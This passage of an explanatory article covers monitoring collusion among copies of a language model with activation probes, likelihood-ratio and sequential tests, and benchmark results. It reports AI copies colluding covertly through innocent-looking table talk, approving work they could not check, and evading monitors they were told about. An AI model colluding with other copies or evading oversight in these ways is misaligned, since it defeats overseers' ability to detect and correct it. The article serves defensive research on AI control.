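Scores from copies of the same model are rarely independent, though, because the copies share weights and often much of their prompt. If their task is to write a spy novel, the probe may score all of them high for the same harmless reason. When every pair of scores has a correlation of $\rho$, the formula becomes

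$$z = \frac{s_1 + \dots + s_n}{\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}}$$

With $\rho$ at 0.3, the ten copies have a combined score of 1.64, which about 5% of honest groups would reach. Adding more copies at this correlation barely raises the combined score. A thousand copies that each score 1 would have a combined score of 1.8, compared with 31.6 if they were independent.

### Searching for an unknown subgroup

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, treat collusion as a statistical problem of this kind. They give each copy a probe score and combine the scores to test whether some unknown subgroup is colluding. The basic tool is the likelihood ratio:

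$$\Lambda = \frac{p_1(s)}{p_0(s)}$$

Here $p_1(s)$ is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of the scores if a particular group is colluding, and $p_0(s)$ is their probability if nobody is. Suppose that collusion raises a copy's average score from 0 to 1. A score of 1 is then 1.65 times as probable for a colluder as for an honest copy, which is weak evidence. Ten independent scores of 1 are $1.65^{10}$, or about 150, times as probable if the copies are colluding. When both possibilities are fully specified, no other test catches more collusion at the same false positive rate, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

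In practice, a monitor doesn't know which copies might be colluding. A set of $n$ copies has $2^n$ subsets, and leaving out the empty set and the $n$ single copies gives $2^n - n - 1$ possible groups. Four copies have 11 possible groups and ten copies have 1,013. The monitor can use the group that best fits the scores, or average the likelihood ratios over all groups. Neither is guaranteed to be the best test, and Rose and colleagues know of no test that is. They suspect that none exists, because the best choice depends on how many copies collude and how clearly each one's score shows it. Two invented cases, with independent scores, illustrate the problem:

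| Scores of ten copies | Highest score | Honest groups with a highest score at least as high | Combined score | Honest groups with a combined score at least as high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One at 4, nine at 0 | 4 | 0.03% | 1.26 | 10% |
| All at 1 | 1 | 82% | 3.16 | 0.08% |

An alarm based on the highest score would catch the first group and miss the second, while an alarm based on the combined score would do the opposite.

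Searching through the groups also produces some that look suspicious by chance. Among ten honest copies, the three highest scorers typically have a combined score of about 1.8. The threshold therefore has to be higher than for a group chosen in advance. If collusion shifts every colluder's score equally, the search doesn't need to check all 1,013 groups. The most suspicious group of any given size consists of the highest scorers, so a program can sort the ten scores and compare just nine groups, one for each size from two to ten.

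### A benchmark for collusion

Rose and colleagues built a benchmark called NARCBench to test these ideas. Its training scenarios are committee meetings between four copies of the same open model. In the collusion runs, two of the copies have secret instructions to push for the worse of two options, and they can talk privately before the meeting. In one scenario, a hospital committee decides which of two patients gets a liver, and the colluders have to favour the patient with the poorer prognosis because a major donor wants it. They kept the 36 of the 50 collusion runs in which both colluders voted as instructed and showed signs of coordination, and trained a linear probe on these runs to tell colluders from honest members.

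They then compared five ways of getting from the four copies to one verdict. The simplest takes the highest probe score. Another, Deception Split, sorts the scores from highest to lowest and compares the top two with the bottom two:

$$S = \frac{s_{[1]} + s_{[2]}}{2} - \frac{s_{[3]} + s_{[4]}}{2}$$

The subtraction cancels anything that raises all four scores equally, such as a shared prompt. It would also cancel the signal if all four copies colluded. Activation Alignment measures how similar the copies' activation vectors are, without using the probe. The other two methods are small trained classifiers, one using summary statistics of the scores and the other using the activations.

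Rose and colleagues tested all five without further training on six new kinds of teamwork, including code review, stock analysis and news reporting. They also tested them on a blackjack game in which two players covertly share information about the cards through ordinary-looking table talk. The table shows AUROCs:

| Model | New tasks, best method | Card game, best method | Card game, worst method |
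| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

(The figure for gpt-oss on new tasks covers only three of the six, because in the others it refused to collude or its attempts failed the researchers' checks.)

The card game is the more impressive test because the players' messages were meant to look innocent. But the "best method" columns overstate how well an overseer would do, since the researchers could identify the best method only after the tests, and an overseer would have to choose one beforehand. Activation Alignment was the best method for gpt-oss in both tests, yet it scored 0.48 on Qwen's new tasks, which is no better than guessing.

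AUROC also doesn't show how the methods perform at a strict threshold. On Llama's new tasks, the best method caught only 38% of collusion at a false positive rate of 1%, though in the card game one method caught all of it. Both figures are rough because the tests contained 36 and 20 honest runs, so one false alarm gives a false positive rate of about 3% or 5%.

Language models that read the table talk did worse. Qwen3 32B flagged one of the 20 collusive games, and three when the researchers told it what kind of cheating to look for. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, including the honest ones. It classified every game correctly after seeing examples of cheating from similar games, but a monitor would rarely have such examples in advance. With examples from the committee meetings, which the probes were trained on, Claude caught 11 of the 20 collusive games with no false alarms.

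### Instructions or decisions

In the committee runs, every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest copy did. The probe might therefore be detecting the instructions, like the deception probe that failed once true and false answers came with the same character prompt. Rose and colleagues tried to prevent this by varying the wording and keeping the instructions out of the user prompts in the public discussion. But the colluders' system prompts still contained the instructions, which could affect the activations.

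Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this explanation on committees of three to eight copies of Qwen3 14B. They added refusers, which were copies given the same instructions as the colluders plus a note that they had decided not to go along, and which then refused in the private channel. A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' recipe could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Adding refusers to the training data raised the AUROC to 1.00. When they removed the instructions and private messages from the context and reran the model on the same public messages, it fell to 0.61. Part of this drop may have occurred because the probe had never been trained on contexts edited in this way.

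They also gave copies identical instructions to collude and let each decide whether to join in. A probe trained to separate those that joined from those that refused can't rely on the instructions, because both groups have them. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on new scenarios. On colluders and refusers from the main experiment, it still reached 0.73 with the instructions removed, so the activations contain some information about the decision. But as a monitor, the best version of this probe caught only 45% of collusion attempts at a false positive rate of 1%. Its worst false alarms were on copies that had coordinated privately for honest reasons. More training examples did not help.

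A probe that detects instructions can still be useful when the overseer can't see the instructions, for example because an attacker has hidden them in a document that the copy reads. The probe may also respond to a collusive goal when there are no instructions. Mohsin and Rahman trained such a goal into the weights of some committee members, and the probe separated them from members trained on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995. However, the old threshold no longer worked, because it flagged 21% of the committees with honestly trained members as well as every committee with the implanted goal. The test covered ten scenarios, and the probe could be responding to some other effect of the training.

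A steering experiment suggests that the model uses the information the probe detects. Mohsin and Rahman erased the probe's direction from the colluders' activations while the colluders were writing, and the share of successful attempts fell from 41% to 26%. Erasing a random direction did not lower the share. Pushing refusers' activations along the probe's direction was not enough to make them collude.

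The timing of a test can also inflate its results. A rule that flags any vote for the colluders' option has an AUROC of 0.990 after a committee has voted, but detects nothing before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman therefore scored committees before the vote and counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. Rose and colleagues used activations from the final round in their new tasks. Copies may already be giving their verdicts in that round, so some scores on these tasks may partly reflect the outcome.

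Scoring before the vote makes collusion much harder to detect from the text. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder had publicly argued for the target option by then. A classifier given every member's public position in every round detected none of these attempts at a 1% false positive rate, while the probe trained with refusers detected 77%. Much of the probe's advantage must come from detecting the instructions, which never appear in the public discussion.

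### Whether combining the scores helped

On Mohsin and Rahman's committees, the simplest rule, raising the alarm based on the highest single score, did best. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 86% of attempts, while two methods that searched for the most suspicious subgroup caught 85% and 76%. Combining scores did not improve detection because at least one colluder usually scored high enough to raise the alarm alone.

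The search was more useful for working out who was involved. One version compares the average score of each possible group $C$ with the average of everyone else, allowing for the sizes of the two groups:

$$S(C) = \frac{\bar{s}_C - \bar{s}_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{1/|C| + 1/|\text{rest}|}}$$

The method identified exactly the right copies without being given their number. Because the scores depend mostly on which copies have the instructions, this result mainly shows that the method can find those copies.

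Rose and colleagues' card game gave similar results. The highest score from any single copy had an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.00 on the three larger models. Comparing the copies with one another made a large difference only on gpt-oss, where it raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.99. Instructed collusion therefore usually shows in at least one copy. Neither study has a clear example of the case in the ten-copy calculation, where every copy looks normal and only the group stands out.

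### Collusion without instructions

Rose and colleagues also tried their methods where nobody had told the copies to collude. They used a set-up by Shi and colleagues in which two copies must accept or reject each other's work over ten rounds. A bug limits the length of messages, so neither copy can send enough for the other to check the work properly. At least one copy accepted the work anyway in 229 of 480 rounds. According to Claude Sonnet 5, a copy put the collusion into words in only 2 of those rounds, when it justified its verdict or reflected on it afterwards.

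The methods trained on committees transferred poorly. Three of the five, including the one that uses the highest single score, were no better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. It is also uncertain whether this behaviour counts as collusion. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the copies may just have shown poor judgement, in which case a collusion probe should not have flagged them.

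Transcripts can still help detect collusion, despite the 2 cases in 229. Mohsin and Rahman applied their own probe to episodes released by Shi and colleagues and got an AUROC of 0.50. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.89, because the copies in those episodes discussed the collusion openly in their messages to each other. A monitor that read only the justifications could have missed those discussions.

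A second test, modelled on the July incident, used copies of gpt-oss 120B. In 1,152 runs, only four copies shared a solution with the others, so the best AUROC of 0.74 means very little. The probe had also been trained on a different model, whose activations had to be cut down to fit.

Copies that know about a monitor may also be harder to catch. When Rose and colleagues told every copy that it was being evaluated, their best average AUROC on the new tasks and the card game fell from 0.89 to 0.83. When Mohsin and Rahman told copies that a monitor was reading their activations, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 71%. It fell to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade the monitor. False alarms almost disappeared at the same time, and resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Neither study trained copies to evade a monitor.

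### From eight copies to hundreds

The largest groups in either study had eight copies, while about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Even increasing the group from four copies to eight made detection worse on the new tasks. With two colluders among copies of Qwen3 32B, the best AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.64. With four colluders among eight, it was 0.74. In the card game, detection remained almost perfect.

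In a large deployment, the monitor also has to work out which copies are connected. Mohsin and Rahman cite an experiment by Makins and colleagues in which an attack split across several copies got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies were connected. Testing every combination is impractical. A thousand copies form 499,500 pairs, so a test with a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 5,000 honest pairs. Records of which copies have exchanged messages could narrow the search, but they would miss channels the company doesn't know about, and the agents in the July incident were not supposed to have any channel.

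Watching a group for longer could compensate for weak signals. Checking it again and again with an ordinary test would eventually produce a false alarm by chance. Rose and colleagues propose a method that avoids this. After each round $t$, the monitor turns the new scores into a number $E_t$ that averages at most 1 when the group is honest, whatever happened in earlier rounds, and multiplies it into a running total:

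$$W_t = W_{t-1} \cdot E_t, \qquad W_0 = 1$$

It raises the alarm when $W_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. With $\alpha$ at 1%, $W_t$ has to reach 100, which would take ten rounds if every round multiplied it by 1.65. The chance that an honest group ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often the monitor checks. This guarantee depends on a correct model of honest scores, including how they are correlated. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a large scale.

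None of these methods would detect the ten thousand copies that advise customers to sell the same share. Rose and colleagues define collusion as harmful action by copies that have communicated with each other, and these copies have neither communicated nor done anything harmful individually. Their activations might be unusually similar, but one would expect that of copies of one model answering similar questions. The argument from composition holds here, and the remedy is to measure the group's behaviour directly. The company could count how often its copies recommend selling each share, which doesn't require reading activations.
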